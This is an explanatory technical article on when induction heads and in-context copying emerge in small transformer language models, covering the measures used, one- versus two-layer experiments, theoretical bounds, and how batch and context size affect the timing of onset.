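# When Induction and In-Context Copying Appear in Small Language Models: The Roles of Model Size and Training Data

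## What induction is and how its onset is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Early in training, most models learn to predict B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the same passage. Researchers call this skill induction. Because the prediction comes from the passage rather than from ordinary knowledge of the language, induction works on invented names and random strings as well as on familiar phrases. It usually appears abruptly, and some small models never acquire it.

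Much of the interest in induction comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that the components responsible for induction might also account for most of the benefit a model gets from a long context. They consider their evidence strong for small, simplified models but mainly correlational for large ones. Induction is convenient to study whether or not they are right, because researchers can test for it using only random tokens and, in small models, trace the mechanism to single components.

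### Tokens, heads and updates

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the model processes sequences from a large collection of text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1. After each batch of sequences, the training algorithm makes an update, which changes the model's weights, also called parameters, in a direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The batch size is the number of sequences used for one update, and the context size is the number of tokens in one sequence.

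The models in these experiments are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector of numbers, and each layer uses these vectors to compute updates that it adds to them. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns each vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

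An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention weight that position gets, and the weights add up to 1. The head then takes information from the positions in proportion to their weights and adds it to the current position's vector. Where a head attends and what it copies depend on different weight matrices, so the measures below can test the two separately.

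### Two heads on a short sequence

Given the sequence "K R T M K", induction predicts R next, because R followed K earlier. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit in which two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the position just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's vector. An induction head in the later layer then uses this information to predict R.

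| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Ideal attention of the induction head at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 |
| 2 | R | preceded by K | 1 |
| 3 | T | preceded by R | 0 |
| 4 | M | preceded by T | 0 |
| 5 | K | preceded by M | 0 |

At position 5 the induction head forms its query from the current token, K. Its keys come from the marks, so the query matches the key at position 2, which is marked "preceded by K". The head attends to that position, reads that the token there is R, and raises R's logit. The identity of R has almost no effect on the matching and is used only for the copying, so the same pair of heads can handle any A and any B. The later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output, a dependence that Olsson and colleagues call K-composition. A standard one-layer model has no earlier head to write the marks.

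Real heads follow this sketch closely but not completely. Redwood Research studied the circuit in two-layer models without MLPs, and Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues. The researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding position recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form "A B … A" recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

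The circuit can also work with positions, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. In the example, an earlier head at the second K attends to the first K and copies its position, 1. The later head adds one and attends to position 2. The prediction and the final attention pattern are the same, but no head has marked R as "preceded by K". The models that Olsson and colleagues trained themselves could not use this mechanism, because their design does not add positional information to the vectors that the heads read.

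### Measures of heads and measures of output

Because the wiring can vary, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the statistical regularities of English cannot help. The head must show prefix matching, which means attending to the token that induction would suggest comes next, and copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Both conditions are needed because, in models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score. The scores form a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on the chosen cut-off.

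The **prefix-matching score** covers the attention half of the definition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, take a random sequence of n tokens, usually 50, write it twice in a row, and average the attention of head h from each token in the second copy to its target in the first:

PM(h) = (1/n) · Σ attention of h from position i to position i − n + 1, for i = n + 1, …, 2n

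With n = 50, position 51 repeats position 1, and its target is position 2, which holds the token that followed the first occurrence. Experimenters usually report the score of the best head in the model. Olsson and colleagues use four copies of a sequence of 25 random tokens and average over ten examples. A token in the fourth copy has three earlier targets, so scores from the two methods may differ.

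The 2022 definition also contains a slip in wording that could mislead anyone implementing the measure. It says the head attends to tokens "followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In "K R T M K", with the final K as the current token, that would be M. The explanation directly after the definition makes clear that the intended target is R, the token after the earlier K.

The score also needs a baseline, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a context of 4 tokens already scores 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to be better than chance at the 1% level, a head must score at least 0.72 in a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 in a context of 8 and 0.16 in a context of 16.

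**Logit attribution** covers the copying half. Multiply a head's output z by the output matrix W of its attention block and by the matrix U that turns vectors into logits, and the result is one number per vocabulary token, the head's direct contribution to that token's logit:

c = z · W · U

LA(h) = max(0, c(B) − m) / Σ max(0, c(t) − m)

Here B is the right token, m is the mean contribution, and the sum runs over the tokens t in the test sequence. A high value means that the head mostly promotes the right token. The measure leaves out the head's effects through later layers, so it can understate the contribution of a head whose output needs further processing. A companion score for previous-token heads is the average attention from each position to the one before it, on ordinary text.

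Two further measures ignore the heads and look at the model's predictions on the second copy. They measure in-context copying, the reproduction of a sequence from earlier in the context:

Recall accuracy = (1/n) · (number of positions in the second copy where the right token is the model's top prediction)

Mean rank = (1/n) · Σ rank of the right token among all vocabulary tokens, over the same positions

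The first token of the second copy is unpredictable because there is no sign that the copy has begun, so with n = 50 even flawless induction gets only 49 tokens right. Accuracy and mean rank can behave very differently during training. If the right token climbs from rank 50,257 to rank 2, the mean rank improves enormously but accuracy is still zero. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues saw prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank all change abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy following slightly later. An experiment that records only accuracy can therefore miss induction that the other measures show.

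The **in-context learning score** is the least direct of the measures. On ordinary text, a model that makes good use of its context should predict late tokens better than early ones:

ICL = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues chose these two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that others led to the same conclusions. They sometimes subtract in the opposite order, so lower is better in some of their plots, while higher is better in the form above. The score is measured in nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the right token is, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction raises this score, but so does anything else a model can learn from 450 more tokens, such as the topic or the author's style. The score is therefore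 weak evidence of induction on its own, but it becomes informative when it jumps at the same time as the heads' scores.

### Three ways to date an onset

All these measures produce curves over training that are typically flat, then steep, then flat again. The onset is where the steep part begins, and researchers have located it in several ways.

One approach looks for the steepest part of the curve, or for its sharpest bend. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how the language model BERT acquires syntax, pick the time t that maximises

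[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed interval. Aoyama and colleagues describe this method as taking the "sharpest slope", but the formula compares the slope after t with the slope before it. It finds the point of greatest acceleration, at the foot of the rise, whereas the steepest slope lies further up.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) define onset as the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) at which the measure exceeds a set threshold. They prefer this method because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the curve. Aoyama and colleagues instead fit three connected straight lines to the curve, one for each phase, and define onset as the first knot, where the flat line meets the rising one.

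An invented curve shows how far these can drift apart. Suppose a prefix-matching score develops like this:

| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

For the same model and measure, the estimated onset ranges from update 400 to update 600, depending on the method. The sharpest bend, with Δ = 100, is at update 400, and the best fit of three connected lines has its first knot at about 430. A threshold of 0.2 puts the onset at 500, and a threshold of 0.5 puts it at 600. The slope is steepest between those two updates.

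The disagreement between the threshold method and the line fit matters most when an experiment compares runs whose curves have different shapes. If two scores start rising at the same time but one climbs more slowly, the slower one crosses any threshold later, so the threshold method gives it a later onset. The line fit estimates the knot, where the rise begins, separately from the slope of the rising segment. Its weakness is that it assumes three straight lines describe the curve.

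The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely any of the methods can date onset. Aoyama and Wilcox saved checkpoints of their own models at doubling intervals up to 256 million tokens, so a threshold first exceeded at the 64-million checkpoint may have been crossed at any point after 32 million. The onset also depends on the measure. In BERT, Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns mirroring grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test jumped. Recall accuracy lags behind prefix matching in a similar way, so comparing onsets from different measures requires care.

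### Later in updates, earlier in tokens

Training time has two clocks, updates and tokens, and the conversion depends on the configuration:

tokens seen = updates × batch size × context size

If two runs process different amounts of text per update, the clocks can put their onsets in opposite orders. Aoyama and colleagues give onsets for a two-layer GPT-2 model with a context size of 1,024, averaged over three random seeds. They print values of about 3.5 and 2.9, which make sense as base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. Converted back, they give:

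| Batch size | Tokens per update | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | about 3,214 | about 53 million |
| 512 | 524,288 | about 813 | about 426 million |

With the small batch, induction starts after four times as many updates but one-eighth as many tokens. Whether larger batches make induction start earlier therefore depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

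The difference matters when the amount of text is fixed. Both runs used one billion tokens, enough for about 61,000 updates at the small batch size and about 1,900 at the large one. The onset comes 5% of the way through the small-batch run and 43% of the way through the large-batch run. If both had stopped after 200 million tokens, only the small-batch run would have reached the onset.

### Depth, parameters and tokens as different scales

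Claims that induction depends on "scale" can refer to the number of layers, the number of parameters or the amount of training. Layers and parameters usually increase together. The GPT-2 models of Aoyama and colleagues have 2, 12 and 24 layers and 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, so comparing them alone cannot show whether an effect comes from depth or parameter count. Olsson and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Their small models have one to six layers of constant width, and at each depth they trained one model with MLPs and one without. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard layer's weights, so the models in each pair have substantially different parameter counts at the same depth.

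Parameter counts are also hard to compare across papers because some include the table of token vectors and others leave it out. The "50-million" model of Aoyama and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so this table alone takes up about 39 million parameters, and the model's two layers contain most of the rest. Olsson and colleagues leave such tables out of their counts. Their four-layer "13-million" model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, so including them would add at least 33 million parameters. The two models are therefore about the same size, even though the first is labeled as about four times as large.

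The amount of training can be counted in total tokens seen or in unique tokens. The two counts differ after the first epoch, or full pass through the training text, because repeated tokens add only to the total. Olsson and colleagues never showed a model the same data twice, and Aoyama and colleagues trained for a single epoch of one billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox sampled one billion tokens and followed their GPT-2 models up to ten billion, which implies about ten epochs, but the onset came at around 64 million tokens, well within the first epoch.

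Induction needs A and B to recur within one sequence, which is different from text repeating across epochs. When a sentence comes back in a later epoch, the earlier copy is no longer in the context, so no head can attend to it, and the model can benefit only from what its weights have stored. How often tokens recur within a sequence (frequency) and how consistently the same token follows them again (reliability) depend on the text and the context size, and extra epochs don't change either.

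## One layer against two: the 34 transformers of 2022

The claim that induction needs at least two layers rests largely on an experiment from March 2022, in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. Later work has revised some of its numbers, especially the amount of text a model sees before induction starts, but the contrast between one layer and two has held up better.

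### The models and their training

| Series | Layers | Vector length | Heads per layer | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | 768 | 12 | web pages, books, about 10% Python code |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | 768 | 12 | the same |
| Small, second dataset | as in the two series above | 768 | 12 | books only |
| Smeared keys, with unmodified controls | 1 and 2 | 768 | 12 | the same as the first series |
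| Full-scale, with MLPs | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24, 40 | 512 to 5,120 | 8 to 48 | an improved version of the first mixture |

The full-scale models have from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, excluding the token tables. All the models had a context of 8,192 tokens, which is long for the small ones. The small models trained for 10,000 updates on about 10 billion tokens, and the researchers saved a snapshot every 50 updates. The full-scale models had seen 2.15 billion tokens after 2,048 updates, or about a million per update, which implies a batch of 128 full-length sequences. The batch size for the small models works out to about the same.

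Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Agreement among the 34 curves is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 34 independent runs would be, particularly about timing.

### From 0.15 to 0.4 nats

Early in training, every model had an in-context learning score below 0.15 nats, so the right token was at most about 1.16 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. In the models with two or more layers, the score then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, which made the right token about 1.49 times as probable. Olsson and colleagues place the rise between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise flattened steadily, showed a bump. The one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained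 much from a long context.

The change also shows up in single predictions. The name "Dursleys" occurs several times in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, and the models were much better at completing it after the transition. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction would explain this second effect, whereas a general improvement in the use of context would not obviously produce it. The researchers point out that the passage is only an anecdote.

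After the rise, the score stayed level for the rest of training and varied little with model size. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both ended up near 0.4 nats. The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and from then on all the models improve by a similar amount. Because the score subtracts one late loss from another, it cancels the advantage that the large models already have at token 50. It can show that a model has gone through the transition, but it is a poor measure of how good the model's induction is.

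The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens needs more caution than the rise itself. In their technical description of the small models, Olsson and colleagues put the transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps only slightly with the window in their main text. This lower range also overlaps with the warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens of training, when the learning rate (the factor that scales each update) gradually increases. The researchers saw no sign that a scheduled change set off the transition, and the models trained only on books went through it in the same way. But the models shared much of their set-up, including the context size and the number of tokens per update early in training, which may explain some of the agreement between sizes. Small GPT-2 models with other settings start the transition far below 2.5 billion tokens, so the window is best read as a description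 of these training runs.

The timing is also coarse for the full-scale models. The researchers saved a snapshot each time the number of updates doubled, which gives 14 or 15 per model. For models with up to 16 layers, the snapshots nearest the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore easily look simultaneous.

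### Putting the previous token into the key

A two-layer model has more parameters than a one-layer model of the same width, so the comparison so far doesn't show whether depth or parameter count matters. Olsson and colleagues favour depth because of how the circuit works. Induction needs a key that contains the previous token, and in a standard first layer no earlier head has written it there.

If this is right, a one-layer model should need only a different key. The researchers therefore built what they call smeared keys. For each head h, training sets one extra number α, and the key at position j becomes a mixture of its own key and its predecessor's:

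new k(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

The function σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. When σ(α) is near 0, each position carries the key of the token before it. In the sequence "K R T M K", position 2 then has the key of K, but the head still copies information about R from there. The query of the final K matches position 2, so the head raises the logit of R and completes the induction step in a single layer. At intermediate values, the head also attends to the earlier K, which makes the copying less precise.

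With smeared keys, the one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement, while its unmodified control did not. The two-layer model, also with smeared keys, showed it earlier than its control. If induction had been only one of several major causes, part of the two-layer model's improvement should have come early and the rest at the original time, but Olsson and colleagues report no such split.

The modification adds only twelve parameters to a one-layer model with twelve heads, so a shortage of parameters can't have kept the ordinary one-layer models from acquiring the ability. The experiment is less conclusive about which skill the models acquired, since smeared keys would also help with any other skill that depends on knowing the previous token. It also covers only two depths, with one run each.

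Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, obtained a similar result with a closely related design. Their heads can mix in the previous token's value, the vector that holds the information to be copied, as well as its key. This adds four parameters per head. They trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which every repeated token was followed by the same token as before. A standard one-layer model had great difficulty learning the task. A standard two-layer model learned it perfectly, and so did a modified one-layer model, much faster. The modified model was faster partly because its mixing parameters start at random values, so in a model with many heads, some are close to the setting that induction needs before training begins.

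In these experiments, models with four standard layers did not learn faster than models with two. Depth seems to act as a threshold, at least on a task that consists only of induction.

### Removing heads one at a time

Two measures can rise together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from the trained small models and recomputed the in-context learning score. They ran each model once and stored all the attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head using its stored weights. Without the stored weights, removing a previous-token head would also disrupt the attention of the induction head that depends on it, and the resulting loss of in-context learning would be attributed to the wrong head.

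In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on the induction heads, from the beginning of the transition to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the score. The researchers suspect that this is another quirk of the measure, because some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from the context, and a model that loses some of that knowledge has more to gain from the context.

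The method suits attention-only models because their logits are, up to a rescaling, a sum of separate contributions from the heads and from the current token. This no longer holds in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that did not meaningfully depend on it, and when two heads do the same job, removing either one can have little effect even if the job is important. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others, and nobody explained why. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence for these models suggestive. They have no such tests for the full-scale models. They estimate that the compute required grows with the 4/3 power of the parameter count, so testing a model a thousand times larger would take ten thousand times as much compute.

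Their main worry is that, at the transition, a model might acquire a general ability to combine heads from different layers, which could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve the use of context. The one-layer model with smeared keys weakens this objection for small models, because it improves with no layers to combine. The objection still applies to models with dozens of layers, where many other combinations are possible. That the score stays level does not answer the objection either. The loss at token 50 falls throughout training, so the same 0.4 nats may come from harder predictions, and from different mechanisms, late in training than just after the rise. These models therefore provide only part of the evidence on whether induction heads explain in-context learning at large.

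### How large a single layer would have to be

The argument about keys explains why one head in a first layer can't do induction by matching. It doesn't exclude that many heads together might find another way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large such a model would have to be. If it has h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision per number, and it completes every sequence of length n correctly, then

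h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / (2C)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the sequence. The required size grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof treats induction as a communication problem. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at that position in her list. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least k bits of information.

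Suppose Alice and Bob write a sequence together. Bob writes every other token, with a question mark at his chosen position and zeros elsewhere, and Alice's bits fill the gaps. A final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2, they get "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". Induction on the final question mark gives the token after the earlier one, here 0, which is Alice's second bit. Any model that performs induction therefore solves Bob's problem.

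In a one-layer model, Alice can send Bob a short message that lets him finish the computation. Each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position, so a head's output is a weighted average with one part from Alice's tokens and another from Bob's. Alice adds up her part and sends m numbers and one total weight for each head, which takes h · m · p bits, up to the constant C. Bob adds his own part and reads off the answer. Since no message shorter than k bits can work, h · m · p must grow at least as fast as k, which is half the length of the sequence. This argument fails with a second layer because that layer's keys depend on mixtures of Alice's and Bob's tokens, so neither of them can compute their part alone.

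Two layers need far less. Sanford and colleagues note that if the vocabulary is no larger than the sequence length n, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of n. For 8,192 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is 13. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, mentions a similar bound on a single layer for recognising correctly nested brackets, so the limit is not unique to induction.

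The theorem does not establish why the one-layer models of 2022 failed. They had 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. Multiplying the heads by the vector size gives 9,216, which is already more than the context length before the bits of precision are counted. Since the formula also contains an unspecified constant, the bound doesn't clearly exclude a model of that size. The theorem also concerns perfect performance on every possible sequence, while a language model would benefit from induction that worked most of the time.

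A sufficiently large single layer could copy the whole sequence to the last position if each head fetched the token at a different distance. A powerful enough output stage could then look up the answer in that copy. The proof allows for any output stage, but the attention-only models have none that could do such a lookup, and twelve heads are far too few to fetch 8,192 tokens one by one. The limited contents of the key are still the more direct explanation of their failure.

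### What two layers can represent, and what they learn

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for basic induction. This agrees with the experiments, where the two-layer attention-only model made the transition.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to longer matches. The task is to find every earlier place where the last k tokens occurred and predict each possible next token in proportion to how often it followed them. With k = 1, this is induction that counts all earlier occurrences of the current token. With k = 2, it covers the pattern "A B C … A B", which Redwood Research found in trained heads. Earlier constructions for arbitrary k needed either k heads in a layer or three layers. The new proof shows that two layers with one head each are enough for any k.

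A simpler version has two heads in the first layer. At each position, one head records the last k tokens including the current one, and the other records the k tokens before the current one. Each record is a sum of the tokens weighted by powers of three, so the same tokens in a different order give a different result. The head in the second layer compares the first record at the end of the text with the second record at every earlier position. It attends to the positions where the two match and copies the tokens there. When k = 1, the second of the first-layer heads is a previous-token head.

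These results concern whether some setting of a network's weights can perform the task. They don't establish whether training would find such a setting from a random start, with a given text and number of updates. The construction with two heads in the first layer uses vectors of 6S + 3 numbers for a vocabulary of S tokens. With the vocabulary of the 2022 models, that is 393,219 numbers per position, while the small models had 768. The trained models must therefore do induction in a more compressed and less exact way than the construction does. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also has a proof about learning, but it covers only k = 1 and a simplified version of the two-layer network.

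An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that two layers don't guarantee success in practice. Their standard two-layer model learned the synthetic task perfectly with vectors of 1,024 numbers, but very poorly with vectors of 8. The smaller vectors may not be able to represent the solution, because in the standard circuit a position has to hold both its own token and the previous one in the same vector, and 8 numbers leave little room for both. Or a solution might have existed that training did not reach. The accuracy curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

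During training, a two-layer model can also pass through a stage in which it behaves somewhat like a one-layer model. In a synthetic task, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the induction circuit intact. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly to the predictions, perhaps through skip-trigrams, which are stored rules of the form "if X occurred earlier and the current token is Y, predict Z". These rules need only one layer but work only for combinations stored in the weights, which would explain why a one-layer language model gets some benefit from its context and then stops improving.

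Having only one layer is therefore enough to explain why an ordinary small model lacks induction. If a model with two layers lacks it, the number of layers is not the reason, but the width, the training text or the number of updates might be.

### Two heads in sequence within one layer

The rule also depends on what counts as a layer. In a standard transformer, all the heads in a layer read the same input in parallel. In an informal experiment from 2026, the second of two heads in a single layer could read the output of the first. The experiment compared this model with an ordinary one-layer model and a two-layer one. Each training sequence was a random block of 16 to 48 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256 and repeated over and over.

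The ordinary one-layer model's loss on the repeated part fell from about 5.7 to 2.8 nats and then stopped improving. A loss of 2.8 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 16 equally likely tokens, so the model had learned something useful, but its attention to the tokens that induction would copy never rose above about 0.06. The model with heads in sequence did form an induction head, slightly earlier than the two-layer model, though the two-layer model later reached sharper attention and a lower loss. Disturbing the input to the keys did more damage than disturbing the input to the queries or values, as one would expect if the second head finds its target using information added by the first.

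This is technically induction in one layer, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 results. Those required two layers because one head must read what another has written, and the modified layer allows this within a single layer. The experiment is also consistent with the theorem of Sanford and colleagues, whose proof assumes that all heads read the original tokens. In a standard transformer, the number of layers equals the number of successive attention steps. The experiment separates the two and shows that the number of attention steps is what matters. Smeared keys need only one step because the key already contains the previous token.

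The choice of data limits what the experiment can show. In a sequence that repeats with a fixed period, a model can predict the next token by working out the period and copying from that distance, without matching any tokens. Varying the block length makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, and the ordinary one-layer model seems to have done it approximately, spreading its attention over positions roughly one block back. The sequential model's attention patterns and the damage from disturbed keys are therefore stronger evidence of real induction than its low loss.

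## When induction starts in small GPT-2 models: batch size, context size and model size

Even among transformers with enough layers for induction, the onset varies widely. Aoyama and Wilcox found it at around 64 million tokens in a small GPT-2 model and at around 2 billion in larger models from another family, a roughly thirtyfold difference. They were studying how people read. The probabilities that a language model assigns to words help predict how long readers spend on each word, and the fit improves early in training and then often gets worse. Oh and Schuler had reported in 2023 that this turning point comes after about 2 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it comes with the onset of induction and other specialised attention patterns, in which case it should move when the onset does.

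To test this, they trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and added the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from early in training. On three of their four reading datasets, the turning point moved with the onset. The 2-billion-token figure therefore seems to reflect settings that the earlier models shared.

The models behind the thirtyfold range differ in more than batch size. The model at the lower end has two layers, a batch size of 4 and a context size of 1,024. The Pythia models have at least six layers, a batch size of 1,024, a context size of 2,048 and different training text. (Aoyama and Wilcox give Pythia's batch size as 2,048, apparently confusing it with the context size.) Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that the onset depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens, and left the exact relation to later work.

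### Thirty-five training runs

Aoyama and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to predict from a run's settings, before the run began, when induction would start. They ran most of their experiments on a two-layer GPT-2 model with 50 million parameters. In one series of runs, they kept the context size at 1,024 and repeatedly doubled the batch size from 4 to 512. In the other, they kept the batch size at 16 and repeatedly doubled the context size from 4 to 2,048. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters in seven configurations each, and used six already trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

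Every GPT-2 run used a billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 collection. The learning rate rose to 0.0005 during the first 1% of updates and then declined along a cosine curve. Each run produced 30 checkpoints, spaced 10 million tokens apart between 10 and 100 million tokens and 100 million apart after that. The estimated onset of induction comes from lines fitted to the prefix-matching score, so it can fall between checkpoints, but it is less certain in runs where induction starts late.

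Contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens were too short for induction, so those runs have no onset. That leaves 15 onsets from the smallest model, 14 from the two larger GPT-2 models and 6 from Pythia. The run with batch size 16 and context size 1,024 is in both series, so it must be counted twice among the 15. The fit also includes a context size of 32, where induction heads were at most very weak, so that onset is doubtful.

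### From a straight line to a power law

Aoyama and colleagues assumed that each setting multiplies the number of updates before onset by some power of its own value. With U for updates, B for batch size, C for context size and P for the number of parameters, this gives

U = e^α · B^β · C^γ · P^θ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log U = α + β · log B + γ · log C + θ · log P

This is an ordinary linear regression, which finds the four constants that minimise the squared errors in log U. The estimate of θ was close to zero, so they dropped the last term and fitted the rest again. The result was α = 13.26, β = −0.37 and γ = −0.62, or

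updates to onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying both sides by B · C, the number of tokens per update, gives the onset in tokens:

tokens to onset = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. A preprint from February 2026 gives 750,000 instead, which seems to be left over from the first version of the paper, where α was 13.5. Using 750,000 with the current exponents gives onsets that are 31% too late.

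In that first version, the exponents were −0.51 for batch size and −0.56 for context size, and Aoyama and colleagues rounded both to −0.5. The onset would then depend only on B · C, the number of tokens per update. The later fit doesn't support this simplification. Its 95% confidence intervals, −0.45 to −0.29 for the batch exponent and −0.76 to −0.47 for the context exponent, don't overlap. According to the later equation, induction starts after about 2,800 updates with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and after about 5,600 with 256 sequences of 64 tokens, even though both batches contain 16,384 tokens. A likely reason is that longer sequences contain more repeated pairs of tokens.

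### Fewer updates but more text

Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so increasing the batch size or context size reduces the number of updates before onset but increases the number of tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates by a factor of 2^0.37, or about 1.29. Each update processes twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by a factor of 2^0.63, or about 1.55. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by a factor of 1.54 and increases the tokens by a factor of 1.30.

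One explanation is based on noise in the weight updates. The training algorithm estimates the best direction for changing the weights by averaging over the sequences in a batch. When the batch is small, the estimate depends heavily on which sequences it contains, and many of the changes cancel out over time. Averaging over four times as many independent sequences halves the random error. If noise were the only obstacle, doubling the batch size would halve the number of updates before onset, and onset would always come after the same number of tokens.

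Once the estimate is accurate, more averaging improves it little. The learning rate still limits how far each update moves the weights, so the model needs some minimum number of updates however large the batch is. In this regime, doubling the batch size would double the number of tokens before onset. The fitted exponent of 0.37 lies between these two extremes. The critical batch size is the size at which the benefit of larger batches starts to run out, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that it governs the onset of induction too. They did not measure the noise, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

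### The law against six repeated configurations

For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the denominator is 16^0.37 · 1,024^0.62, or about 2.79 · 73.5 = 205. Dividing 574,000 by 205 gives a prediction of about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per update. The observed average over three random seeds was 53 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, the denominator grows to about 739, and the prediction is 776 updates, or 407 million tokens. The observed average was 426 million.

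Both predictions are slightly low, partly because of rounding. With all the decimals that Aoyama and colleagues report, they become 48 and 424 million. Three seeds are available for four other configurations as well, and there the law does less well:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, predicted | Updates, observed | Tokens, predicted | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million | 21 million |
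| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million | 426 million |

Chance differences between seeds can't account for the larger prediction errors. The standard deviation across seeds ranges from about 2% to 16%. It is about 2% at a context size of 2,048, where induction starts more than 50% later than predicted.

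The law underestimates the effect of increasing batch size when batches are small and overestimates it when they are large. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by 70%, where the law implies 54%, but raising it from 128 to 512 cut them by only 16%, where the law implies 40%. Context size follows a similar pattern. Raising it from 64 to 256 cut the updates by 67%, and raising it from 256 to 1,024 cut them by 52%, but doubling it to 2,048 cut them by only 11%, where the law implies 35%.

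A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the onset appears to follow a curve that flattens at large batches. An onset approaching a minimum number of updates would produce this flattening. With a context size of 1,024 and this learning rate, that minimum may not be far below 800 updates.

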